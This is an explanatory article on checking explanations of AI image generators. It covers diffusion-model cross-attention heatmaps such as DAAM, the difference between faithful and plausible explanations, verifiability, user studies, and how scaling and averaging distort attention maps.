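# Checking explanations of AI image generators against the images they produce

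## What does an image generator expose, and what can an explanation of it claim?

An AI image generator is a model that produces an image, usually from a written request called a prompt. The best-known kind is the text-to-image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a picture remains. The finished picture doesn't show how the words led to it, so researchers have built tools that produce explanations, which are statements or displays meant to show why the generator produced an image or how it works. Examples include a heatmap over the image for each word of the prompt and a named feature inside the network. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews 98 papers on these diffusion models and treats explainability as one of six properties that bear on trust, along with robustness, fairness, security, privacy and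 factuality.

### From prompt to picture

In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) ran 60 prompts, including "a red apple on a wooden table", through Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model from 2022 that anyone can download.

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder of a model named CLIP. CLIP's vectors are suitable for guiding image generation because they carry image-related information (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023, *Diffusion Explainer*).

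The image side begins with a seed, a number that fixes the starting noise. The same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture, which makes controlled comparisons possible. The noise fills a grid smaller than the final image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the work to this smaller grid to save computation. Their autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, shrinks each side of the image by some factor. With a factor of 8, one of the values they tried, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid.

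Then come the denoising steps, 30 of them in Xiao and Legrady's runs. At each step a network of the U-Net type takes in the noisy grid, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise. A fixed rule, the scheduler, uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner grid. The network acquired this ability in training, where developers compressed an image, added noise ε that they knew, and adjusted the network to make the error

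‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

as small as possible. Here zₜ is the noisy grid at step t, y is the prompt and ε̂ is the network's prediction. A further setting, the guidance scale, governs how strongly the image follows the prompt.

The words enter the U-Net through cross-attention. Every grid position supplies a query vector, and every token supplies a key and a value. In matrix form, with d the length of the vectors,

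Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

For each position, the softmax turns the match between its query and all the keys into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. A position in the middle of the fruit might give "apple" a large weight and "table" a small one. One token's weights across all positions form a cross-attention map, which is used to make the word heatmap. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder converts the grid into pixels in a single pass.

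Someone who runs an open model like this can record the token vectors, the grid after each step, the attention weights in every layer, and the activations of the network's units. They can also alter any of these and generate again from the same seed. These signals are only numbers, so explaining them requires interpretation, and the interpretation can be wrong.

### Newer designs, and what the leading systems disclose

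Other designs expose different signals. Diffusion transformers still remove noise step by step, but they use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, instead of a U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 3, text tokens and image patches attend to one another jointly, so there is no separate cross-attention layer to inspect. Autoregressive generators do not remove noise, so the question "what did the word do at denoising step 12?" has no direct counterpart for them. They produce image codes one after another, each dependent on those before it, and a decoder turns the codes into a picture. Rombach and colleagues objected that the versions of their day forced a two-dimensional image into an arbitrary one-dimensional order.

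The designs of the strongest systems are partly trade secrets. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of images, placed OpenAI's models first, second and third in September 2026, ahead of systems from SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was last of the 165 models. When OpenAI released one of its top three, Images 2.0, in April, it declined to say whether the model was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data and safeguards but doesn't describe the model's architecture.

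Some recent products also plan an image before drawing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and web search to image generation. Geo News' *Canva debuts 'Craft'* (2026) reports that Canva's Craft model first writes a composition plan with positions and relative sizes, then renders it. If the plan has already put the apple left of centre, even a perfect explanation of the renderer won't explain why the apple is there.

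The model whose internals researchers can inspect most easily is old and weak, so findings from it may not carry over to other models. Xiao and Legrady do not claim that the pattern they found over the denoising steps holds for Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux, both diffusion transformers. With a closed system, an outsider can still change the prompt and compare the images, but without control of the seed, they need many images to tell an effect of the wording from chance.

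### What an explanation can claim

Explanations of the apple picture can assert quite different things, and what would refute one may be irrelevant to another.

A heatmap for "apple" is a claim about where the word acted. Xiao and Legrady averaged such maps from late in the generation over 16 seeds, and found that "apple" concentrated on the fruit while "table" spread across the surface under it. A map can be wrong simply because of a display error. A participant in their pilot study noticed that a missing file could make the tool load the wrong panel, which Xiao and Legrady then fixed. A map of the wrong words is false even if it fits the picture. A stronger test would be to suppress "apple" at the highlighted positions only and generate again from the same seed. If the fruit comes out unchanged, the word did not act there in any way that mattered to the image. On a narrower reading, the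 map shows only where the attention weights were high, and it is true if it shows those weights correctly. But people tend to read more into it, and Xiao and Legrady worry that viewers will take their displays as proof of cause.

"The apple is red because the prompt contains 'red'" is a causal claim, and it implies that the apple would not be red without the word. Checking it requires an intervention, which here means deleting "red", generating again with the same seed, and comparing the two pictures. If the apple is still red, the claim fails as it stands. This could easily happen, since apples in photographs are so often red. The word may still be able to affect the colour even though it wasn't needed here, and replacing it with "green" would test that. Lee and colleagues built this sort of comparison into a teaching tool for Stable Diffusion that pairs each prompt with a variant a few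 words apart. In their example, adding a phrase with "pixar" to a prompt for a bunny made the picture more cartoonish and vibrant but didn't change the pose. One pair from one seed is weak evidence, though, because changing the seed alone can change a picture a good deal, so the difference should recur across several seeds.

Other explanations assign a meaning to a part of the model. For example, a tool might label an internal feature "apple". Such features can come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many. The label is a general claim, so a picture of one apple hardly tests it. Green apples that leave the feature inactive would count against the label, as would tomatoes and red balls that activate it. In that case, "round red thing" would be a better label. If the label also means that the feature produces apples,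 increasing the feature's activation should add apples to pictures that had none.

Finally, an explanation may name the training images that mattered, for example by claiming that an apple owes its look to three particular photographs. It would count against this claim if a model trained without those photographs drew the same apple from the same seed. Hardly anyone can run this test on a large model, because it requires retraining. Rombach and colleagues put the training of the strongest diffusion models of 2021 at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. A strong likeness between a photograph and the generated apple suggests influence, but thousands of other photographs may show much the same apple.

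### Checking the image and checking the explanation

Anyone can look at the image and check whether the apple is red and sits on a wooden table. This shows how well the image matches the prompt, but it doesn't show whether an explanation of the image is true. If the generator returns a green apple, the image is wrong, but the explanation "the word 'red' had almost no effect on this picture" may be right. An image that matches the prompt perfectly can also come with a useless heatmap.

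In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already drawn this distinction for models that process language. They argued that a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as it explains its successes. They therefore advised against grading explanations by human-provided correct answers, which reflect people's views of what the model *should* do. The equivalent for images is grading the map for "apple" by how neatly it covers the apple. That grade measures agreement with the viewer, so an accurate map would get a bad mark if the generator had used the word in some strange way.

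Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished two qualities of explanations that people confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, which for an image generator means that it accurately describes what the model computed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. Neither quality guarantees the other, so the apple's heatmap could be plausible, faithful, both or neither.

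| | True of the model (faithful) | False of the model (unfaithful) |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks right (plausible)** | The map for "apple" covers the fruit, and suppressing the word there changes the fruit. | The map covers the fruit, but the tool drew it by running an object detector on the finished picture. |
| **Looks wrong (implausible)** | The map for "apple" spreads over the table, and suppressing the word there changes the table. | The map covers the back wall, and suppressing the word there changes nothing. |

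The top right cell is the most worrying. The object detector uses no information about how the generator works, yet its map would probably look better than a real one. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasons. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. The bottom left cell is also a problem, because a viewer who rejects the odd-looking map loses accurate evidence that the word "apple" leaked into the table.

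Useful explanations can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking displays and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. Better performance by users is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

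Jacovi and Goldberg therefore concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation was true would already understand the model and would not need it. Their objection is to people rating the explanation, so users of explanation tools for image generators can still judge what changed between two pictures. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of this form for heatmaps, called erasure. Removing the parts of the input that the map marks as most relevant should change the output, and removing the least relevant parts should leave it as it was. In the apple example, the tester deletes a word and the viewer reports whether the fruit is different, without judging the map.

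One weakness of erasure is that it assumes the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The words "red" and "apple", for example, each partly imply the other. Deleting either word may still leave a red, apple-like object on the table, and the test would then wrongly indicate that neither word influenced the image.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. For example, a word heatmap might be a good guide for prompts with one object but a poor one for prompts with two. The field still has no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),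 a thesis on language models, describes it as an open validation problem because researchers can only assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task and model.

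## Why should an explanation be checkable against the image?

Since there is no agreed measure of faithfulness, a person given an explanation of an image has to believe it, ignore it or check it themselves. The main argument for making explanations checkable comes from research on AI systems that give advice, and it must be adapted somewhat for image generators.

### Checking an answer

In a common type of experiment, an AI system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Researchers hope the pair will do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance. To explain why this rarely happens, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

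To do better than the AI, the person must reject some of its wrong answers while keeping its right ones. They could tell which are which by solving every problem themselves, but then the AI would save them no work. An explanation is therefore useful when it makes checking the answer easier than finding it.

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI states whether a route leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit, and explains its answer by drawing a line along the route. Without the line, a person would have to trust the AI blindly or search the maze, instead of just checking whether the line crosses a wall. Finding a route may take an exhaustive search, but the effort of checking one grows in proportion to its length. The check can confirm that a route exists, but a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a line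 to the exit the AI names doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would benefit only if they saw the shortest routes to all three.

Reliable checking can make even a poor adviser useful. Suppose that the AI is right with probability a, that the person is right with probability h when working alone, and that the person can always tell whether the AI is right. They accept its right answers and solve the other problems themselves. If those problems are no harder than average, the pair's accuracy is

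a + (1 − a)h.

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%.

Most tasks in this research have no explanation as easy to check as the line through the maze. The typical explanation highlights the words or other features that most influenced the AI. This works well if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, because a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to answer it. But it works badly for judging whether a film review is positive, because the AI may highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects and answer "positive" even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. Here the AI has a credible reason for a wrong answer. It can also have a bad reason for a right answer, so a person who spots the bad reason still has to work out the answer.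 For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, the outcome would be uncertain even with perfect knowledge of the case.

Fok and Weld listed 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 tasks showed it, and in those three the AI's recommendations and confidence scores were enough to produce it without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld devised their theory to explain these results, so the list does not independently test it. The five successful tasks, one maze task and four kinds of question answering, may also suit collaboration for other reasons.

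Further support comes from psychological research on human groups. A group can solve a mathematical problem if only one member has the right answer, as long as that member can demonstrate it to the others. Demonstrating it requires, among other things, that the group has enough information to settle the question.

Fok and Weld also argued that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful. A valid line through the maze proves that the maze has a route, even if the AI reached its answer another way.

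### Checking an account of the model

Evirgen (2023) extended this argument to image generators in the dissertation *Exploring User-Centric Generative Models*. Evirgen claimed that explanations of text-to-image models are inherently more verifiable than traditional explanations of AI, because an image carries more information than the outputs of earlier systems. The claim appears in one sentence of a literature review, and Evirgen gave no other reason for it.

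*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024), a survey of the wider literature on generative AI, also lists verifiability among the "novel and emerging desiderata" for explanations, along with interactivity, security and cost. For an image generator, verifiability could mean either that the explanation should help a person check the image or that the person should be able to check the explanation.

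People rarely need an explanation to check the image, so a heatmap adds little by Fok and Weld's standard. A long prompt with dozens of details might be an exception, if the map showed viewers where each detail should be.

Checking the explanation is harder. In the maze, the person wants to know whether a route exists, and the explanation is a means of finding out. With an image generator, the explanation itself is in doubt, and the picture has to do the job of the line. It often can't, because a picture can agree with a false account of the model. The apple that might have been red without the word is one example. How far the picture should change someone's mind depends on the ratio

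P(picture | account true) / P(picture | account false).

If the image was about equally likely whether the explanation is true or false, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the image is hardly evidence for the explanation, no matter how well the two match.

A 512 by 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, while a system that predicts reoffending may output a single yes or no. The extra detail helps test an explanation of the model only if rival explanations predict different details. For example, the grain of the table and the shadow of the apple could be the same whether or not the word "red" in the prompt mattered. Extra detail can even mislead viewers, because it gives them more to cite in support of whatever explanation they have just heard.

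Faithfulness also matters here. Fok and Weld could set it aside because their user checks the answer directly, so a false account of how the AI reached it does no harm. But when someone wants to know how the AI produced an image, an unfaithful explanation gives them the wrong answer.

The part of the argument that still holds is the demand for an easy check that could expose an error. Images work well for this when the explanation makes predictions about pictures the model has not yet generated. For example, the rival accounts predict different pictures if someone deletes "red" and generates again. The detail in images also becomes useful, because the viewer will notice if the apple has moved or the table has vanished. As with the check in the maze, a failed prediction counts heavily against an account, but a successful one supports every account that predicted the same change.

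### What regular users wanted

Evirgen interviewed eight regular users of text-to-image tools about the explanations they would like. The participants came from the Stable Diffusion and Midjourney communities on Discord, a chat platform, and all had used such tools for at least a year. Five had programming experience, and four knew explanation methods for other kinds of AI. Each interview lasted about an hour. The first ten minutes covered the goals of explanations, and the rest covered possible techniques.

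The participants wanted to find the few words in a prompt that mattered for the image. They also wanted to generalise from single images to a mental model of the generator, and to use that model to predict and control the next images. Users can check explanations that serve these goals by generating more images. For example, a user who thinks that a phrase adds mist to landscapes can put the phrase in a prompt and see whether mist appears.

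The users did not ask for explanations that would help them trust or debug the model. One said that creative work has no right or wrong. Another blamed a model's failure on certain phrases on a lack of training data, and said it didn't change her confidence in the other images. Evirgen concluded that these users debug their prompts instead of the model. Some did want to know when the model failed on a phrase, and two suggested a system that would warn them when a phrase had no effect.

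A convincing image isn't enough to show that a model understands the context and relationships in a scene, because we would also expect one from a model that had only learned which things tend to appear together. One participant nevertheless said that the generated images could be considered proof of such understanding.

All eight users already tested words by changing the prompt and looking at the result. One described phrases that changed an image as expected but did not have the same effect in another prompt. Five mentioned the mental effort of keeping track of their tests without a structured method. So users can check claims about words, but doing so takes more effort than tracing a line through a maze.

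In another study from the dissertation, generating more images corrected the impression given by a misleading display. Evirgen gave 12 people a tool for Stable Diffusion that could replace words in the prompt partway through denoising, with the steps laid out along a slider. One participant remarked that the slider made the influence of the steps look linear, when their effect on the image was far from linear. Participants also drew different conclusions from their trials, though each may have been right about the edits they had tried. One concluded that late steps had almost no effect, while another thought that late changes could noticeably change an object's look because textures form towards the end.

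Four of the eight interviewees suggested surrogate models, which are simpler models that approximate the generator so that people can understand it. One of the four imagined explaining an image as a linear combination of the words in its prompt. Two other interviewees objected that a surrogate adds another layer of uncertainty. One of them asked how anyone could be sure that the separate model accurately represented the original's decision-making. The other, when pressed, fell back on human observation, which is partly subjective. Evirgen added that researchers can measure a surrogate's accuracy for classifiers but have no equally straightforward measure for generative models. This counts against the dissertation's claim of greater verifiability, because here the richer output makes the explanation harder to check.

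The interviews were preparation for an experiment with 473 less experienced people. Interviews with eight enthusiasts can show what some users want, but not how common those wishes are.

### What developers and auditors need

People who build or audit an image generator have to find its faults. Fok and Weld restricted their argument to individual decisions and treated debugging and auditing as separate uses of explanations. People who debug or audit an AI want to know whether its reasoning will work in new cases. Fok and Weld mention a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights an artefact outside the lung. Even if the diagnosis is correct, a developer should worry, because the system may fail on the next patient.

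An explanation that satisfies a user may be useless to a developer. Suppose that adding "studio lighting" to a prompt reliably makes people look younger, and a user attributes this to softer shadows. The user can exploit the effect even if the explanation is wrong. A developer who wants to remove the effect needs to know whether it comes from the shadows or from an association between studio photographs and young people, because the fixes would differ. Both explanations predict younger faces when the phrase is present, so repeating the user's test won't show which is right. The developer could instead ask for hard shadows in a studio, or alter the model's internals, and see whether the faces still look young.

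### What people did with a picture and a heatmap

For *How do people experience the images created by generative artificial intelligence?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in Italy, 15 of whom had never used a text-to-image tool. Each saw 20 images that the researchers had generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts such as "Representation of anger". Participants first described the images without knowing that an AI had made them. The researchers then told them this, revealed the prompts, and showed a heatmap for each image. The researchers said the heatmaps showed which elements were most important for the AI in generating the image. Participants couldn't change a prompt and compare the results.

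The maps often made people more uneasy about the images, because they couldn't see why the highlighted parts mattered. One participant could not connect the central pillar of a pair of scales with justice.

Others changed their interpretation to fit the map. One expected the lenses to be the most important part of a microscope, but the map highlighted the supporting structure and ignored the lenses. The participant reasoned that the structure matters because the other parts can't operate without it. Another pointed out that glasses and telescopes have lenses too, so the structure might be more distinctive, although she still found the lens the most defining part. A third decided that the AI knew more about microscopes than she did. Even participants who criticised the AI could accept the map as accurate. When the map for a lake left out the reflected peaks, one inferred that the AI had probably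 mistaken the reflection for mountains and was not so smart.

The participants may have been right about the model. Rapp and colleagues were studying people's experiences, so they did not include deliberately false maps or score the interpretations for accuracy. But the interviews show how easily people can find a reason for a map once they have seen it. If the map had highlighted the lenses, the first participant would presumably have accepted it for the reason she started with, so that kind of agreement is little evidence that the map is true.

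Participants also used the pictures to guess what was in the training data. One thought that a house looked American and inferred that the model had seen many North American houses. That is plausible, but an auditor would need to look at houses generated from many seeds to establish that the model tends to draw American-looking ones, and would need access to the training data to establish why.

Xiao and Legrady cite the study by Rapp and colleagues as support for the view that interpretations of generated images should connect back to visual evidence, but Rapp and colleagues do not argue for this. They suggest experimenting with how human the model seems in conversation and using generated images to provoke critical reflection in design work. They come closest when they remark that easing people's discomfort would probably require explaining how the technology truly works and why some of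 its products look as they do. That is a reason to want true explanations, but not a way to recognise them. The interviews offer better support, since people who had only a picture and its map could end up explaining away the map's faults.

The other work that Xiao and Legrady cite, *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (2025), is closer to the claim. It presents a method that links people's free-form observations about an explanation to annotations and coordinated visualisations. It aims to make the resulting insights accurate and testable. Its evaluation so far is preliminary and qualitative, and the language model that formats people's comments can introduce errors. Even with these links, if a heatmap misrepresents the model, a comment that describes the heatmap perfectly will repeat the mistake.

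Xiao and Legrady's own tool has a similar limit. It plots a curve of how concentrated a word's attention is at each denoising step, which users can compare with the attention map at that step. But Xiao and Legrady compute the curve from such maps, so the two should agree if the software works, whether or not the attention affected the picture. They ask users to cite maps, steps or overlapping regions in their answers, to discourage them from reading the displays as proof of cause. These citations can show that a user has read the display correctly, but not that the word affected the picture where the map is bright.

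## How is a word's attention map set beside the picture?

A tool makes the heatmap for a word by combining many attention maps from the model. Each cross-attention layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned weights. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, count 128 heads in Stable Diffusion 1. A run of 30 denoising steps therefore produces 3,840 cross-attention maps for the word "apple" alone. How the tool combines them affects what a person sees when comparing the heatmap with the picture.

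### From thousands of grids to one heatmap

The usual method is DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), from *What the DAAM* by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022). They wanted to know which parts of an image each word influences most, and used the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. They decided against altering the input slightly to see what changes, because even small alterations produced very different images in their pilot experiments. Tracing every pixel back through all the steps took too much computation.

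While the model generates an image, DAAM records how much weight each grid position gives to each word, separately for every step, layer and head. The recorded grids differ in size, because the U-Net shrinks the image representation in its deeper layers and then enlarges it again. DAAM enlarges them all to the size of the image, filling in smooth values between the known ones, and adds them up. For word k at pixel (x, y), the result is

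Dₖ(x, y) = Σₜ Σᵢ Σₕ F̃ₜ,ᵢ,ₕ,ₖ(x, y),

where F̃ is the enlarged map from step t, layer i and head h. The software then turns the sums into colours and lays them over the picture.

Some uses need an outline instead of a gradual heatmap. For these, DAAM marks every pixel where

Dₖ(x, y) ≥ τ · max Dₖ.

With the threshold τ at 0.4, a pixel counts if its value is at least 40% of the highest value in the same map.

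### How closely the maps follow objects

Tang and colleagues compared these outlines with ones that people had drawn around the objects in the generated images. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. Suppose the map for "apple" marks 60 squares of a grid, the apple covers 50, and 40 squares are in both. The map and the apple together cover 70 squares, so the IoU is 40/70, or about 57 on a scale of 0 to 100. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all the objects in a test.

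The prompts were captions from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and the same captions with their nouns swapped at random. Tang and colleagues calculated a separate score for nouns in COCO's 80 object classes, because some of the models they compared with DAAM could recognise only those classes. The open-vocabulary score covers every countable noun.

The paper has two versions from 2022, with different scores. The earlier one, *What the DAAM* by Tang, Pandey and colleagues, came out in October. Its abstract gives an mIoU of 61.0 on images from COCO captions and 51.5 for the open vocabulary, but in its results both figures are for the swapped captions, and the ordinary captions scored lower. The best scores are listed below, all at a threshold of 0.4 except the 58.9, which used 0.3.

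| | Ordinary captions, 80 classes | Ordinary captions, any noun | Swapped captions, 80 classes | Swapped captions, any noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, 150 images per set | 53.7 | 45.4 | 61.0 | 51.5 |
| Revised version, 100 images per set | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.9 |

The revised version used Stable Diffusion 2.0, different generation settings and new images, so the higher scores don't show that the method itself improved. In that version, marking the entire image as the object scored only about 20, so the DAAM maps clearly follow objects. But CLIPSeg, a network trained to outline whatever a phrase names in a picture, scored 78.6 and 71.6 on the ordinary captions, outlining objects better than the DAAM maps did without access to the generator's internals.

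Nobody can draw the correct outline for "running", so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate maps for other kinds of words. They sampled 2,800 words from their prompts, across 14 parts of speech, and had three people rate how well each highlighted area reflected the word. After they removed words that a rater found too abstract, such as "the", the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives were rated close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". They said the ratings were meant to show that the maps were plausible. They acknowledged that more than one map could suit the same word, and that their map for "quickly" might also have explained "running".

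### Keeping the steps apart

DAAM sums attention over the whole generation, so it shows where a word received attention but not when. Xiao and Legrady kept DAAM's recording procedure but combined the maps only across layers and heads, which leaves a separate map for each of the 30 steps. Their 60 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fall into five families: an object alone, an object with an attribute, an object with a background, two objects, and a full sentence with several roles. All the words in a prompt share the same 16 seeds. To compare two words, the system subtracts one word's value from the other's for each seed, then averages the differences, so any effect a seed has on both words cancels out.

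The system reduces each map to a few numbers and plots them against the steps. One is entropy, which measures how widely the attention is spread. If Aₜ(i) is the word's map at step t and position i, the system first divides by the total, pₜ(i) = Aₜ(i) / Σⱼ Aₜ(j), and then computes

Hₜ = −Σᵢ pₜ(i) ln pₜ(i).

Entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when one position has all the attention and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the attention is spread evenly over n positions.

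Entropy doesn't register movement, so Xiao and Legrady also measure the change between consecutive steps in three ways:

- the L1 change, Σᵢ |Aₜ₊₁(i) − Aₜ(i)|
- the L2 distance, ‖Aₜ₊₁ − Aₜ‖₂
- the cosine distance, 1 − cos(Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁)

For two words with maps A and B, the interface shows both maps, their overlap, and their signed difference. The overlap, min(A, B), is the smaller of the two values at each position. The difference, A − B, is positive where the first word is stronger and negative where the second is.

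A picture of four cells is enough to see how these measures behave. Suppose the apple is in cell 1 and the table fills the other three.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "apple" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| B, "table" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.31 |
| min(A, B) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| A − B | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | |

The maximum entropy for four cells is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the attention for "table" is spread almost evenly, while the attention for "apple" is more concentrated. The overlap is low everywhere, and the difference is largest in the cell with the fruit.

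If the map for "apple" becomes (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) at the next step, the entropy is still 0.94, because it depends only on the values, not their positions. The L1 change is 1.2, which shows that the attention has moved, but it would also be 1.2 if the attention had moved from the table onto the fruit. A viewer can tell which of these happened only by looking at the map. The map has to come from the same step as the point on the curve, because the attention may be somewhere else at another step.

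In Xiao and Legrady's interface, when the user moves a slider to a step, a red cursor marks that step on the curves and the panels below show the maps. The panels use the closest saved step, which may differ slightly from the one the cursor marks. All the images and maps are computed in advance, so every user sees the same examples but cannot change a prompt to test an idea. A companion demo, StepX, generates images live.

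In the example "a bird on a branch", the attention was spread widely at first and changed a lot from step to step. The changes became smaller in the middle of the generation and were slight by the end. The timeline divides the generation into four named phases, but Xiao and Legrady fixed that number to keep the interface consistent and don't present the phases as real stages in the model. For the apple picture, the difference panel showed the apple as a positive region against the broader area of the table.

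Across the prompt families, the attention maps for adjectives often overlapped with those for the nouns they described, and the maps for backgrounds separated from those for objects. With two objects, either could have the stronger attention in different parts of the image. Xiao and Legrady describe these patterns as consistent with prior expectations. They don't count how many of the 60 prompts showed them, so the cases are more useful as examples of how to read the display than as evidence of how Stable Diffusion behaves.

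Tang and colleagues had already measured overlap on a larger scale, using outlines from DAAM maps in Stable Diffusion 2.0. In 1,000 prompts that named two things, the maps overlapped with an mIoU of 46.7 when the things were of the same kind, like a giraffe and a zebra, and 22.9 when they weren't. The model drew both things correctly in 52% of cases for similar pairs and 61% for the others. Accuracy was above 70% where the maps overlapped little and at most 36% where they overlapped heavily. The overlap panel is therefore useful to check when an object is missing, but it doesn't show that the overlap caused the failure. If the picture contains only a giraffe, the attention for "zebra" may fall on the giraffe because there is no zebra in the picture.

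The maps for adjectives tended to extend beyond those for their nouns, which was less expected. On average, the adjective's map covered 78% of the noun's map, while the noun's covered only 62% of the adjective's. The map for "red" in the apple picture might well extend onto the table, and that would be no reason to suspect a faulty display.

### What scaling hides

Before software can colour a map, it has to decide which values count as bright. Evirgen made keyword heat maps for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a keyword is a phrase between commas in the prompt, such as "digital painting". The formula first averages the keyword's cross-attention maps over all T steps and N heads, on a grid of 32 by 32:

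M′(k) = (1 / TN) Σₜ Σₕ Aₜ,ₕ(k).

It then stretches the result so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

M(k) = (M′(k) − min M′(k)) / (max M′(k) − min M′(k)).

This second step is known as min–max scaling. Consider two words with these averaged maps in the four-cell picture.

| | Raw map | After min–max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Word that is weak everywhere | (0.010, 0.011, 0.010, 0.010) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
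| Word that dominates cell 2 | (0.01, 0.90, 0.01, 0.01) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

The two heatmaps are identical, even though one word took 90% of the attention in its cell and the other took about 1% everywhere, varying by a tenth of that. Min–max scaling gives a fully bright spot to every word whose map varies at all, so the heatmaps can't show users when a word is ineffective. One of Evirgen's interviewees had suggested heatmaps for that purpose.

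Dividing each map by its own maximum makes the shapes distinct again but still loses the level. The weak word becomes (0.91, 1, 0.91, 0.91), which looks almost uniformly bright, and the dominant word becomes (0.01, 1, 0.01, 0.01). A faint map of (0.0001, 0.0090, 0.0001, 0.0001) would look just like the dominant word's. Entropy also loses the level, because calculating it starts with dividing each map by its total. It is 1.39 nats for the weak word and 0.18 for both the dominant word and the faint map.

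DAAM's outlines also depend on each map's own maximum, which casts doubt on one of its early findings. In the earlier version, Tang and colleagues reported that punctuation and conjunctions influence the image most. They measured the share of the picture inside each word's outline, which was 37 to 44% for punctuation and conjunctions and 16 to 19% for numerals and words like "the". By this measure, the weak word above would cover all four cells and the dominant word only one. Broad coverage can therefore mean strong attention across the picture or faint attention that hardly varies. The finding doesn't appear in the revised abstract, and Tang and colleagues note in the revised version that the map for a comma, though shown at full brightness, is weak in absolute terms.

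Scaling can also change a comparison between two words. If the software stretches the maps for "apple" and "table" before comparing them, they become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), which don't overlap. If it instead compares the raw maps and then divides the overlap by its own maximum, the panel is bright in all four cells and the words seem to share the whole picture. Xiao and Legrady say that they normalise the maps, but they don't give the formula for the panels.

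A tool can avoid most of these errors by using one colour scale for all the words in a picture and printing the values beside it. But weak words then look nearly blank, and someone who wants to see where one was strongest has to switch to a separate scale.

### What averaging hides

Suppose the map for "apple" is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) at one step and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) at another. The average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), which looks as if the word was moderately active in two places at once, when it was strongly active in one place at each step.

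The model does different work at different steps. Park, Ju and Lee (2024), in *Explaining generative diffusion models via visual analysis for interpretable decision-making process*, covered random parts of the noisy image at each step and measured how much the network's output changed. They found that the model begins with the regions that carry the main content and moves on to finer detail. Combining the steps still helps to outline objects, since Tang and colleagues got worse outlines when they restricted DAAM to the first or last few steps, or to some of the layers. The combined map is therefore the best one for locating the apple in the finished image, but it is poor for finding out when the apple took shape.

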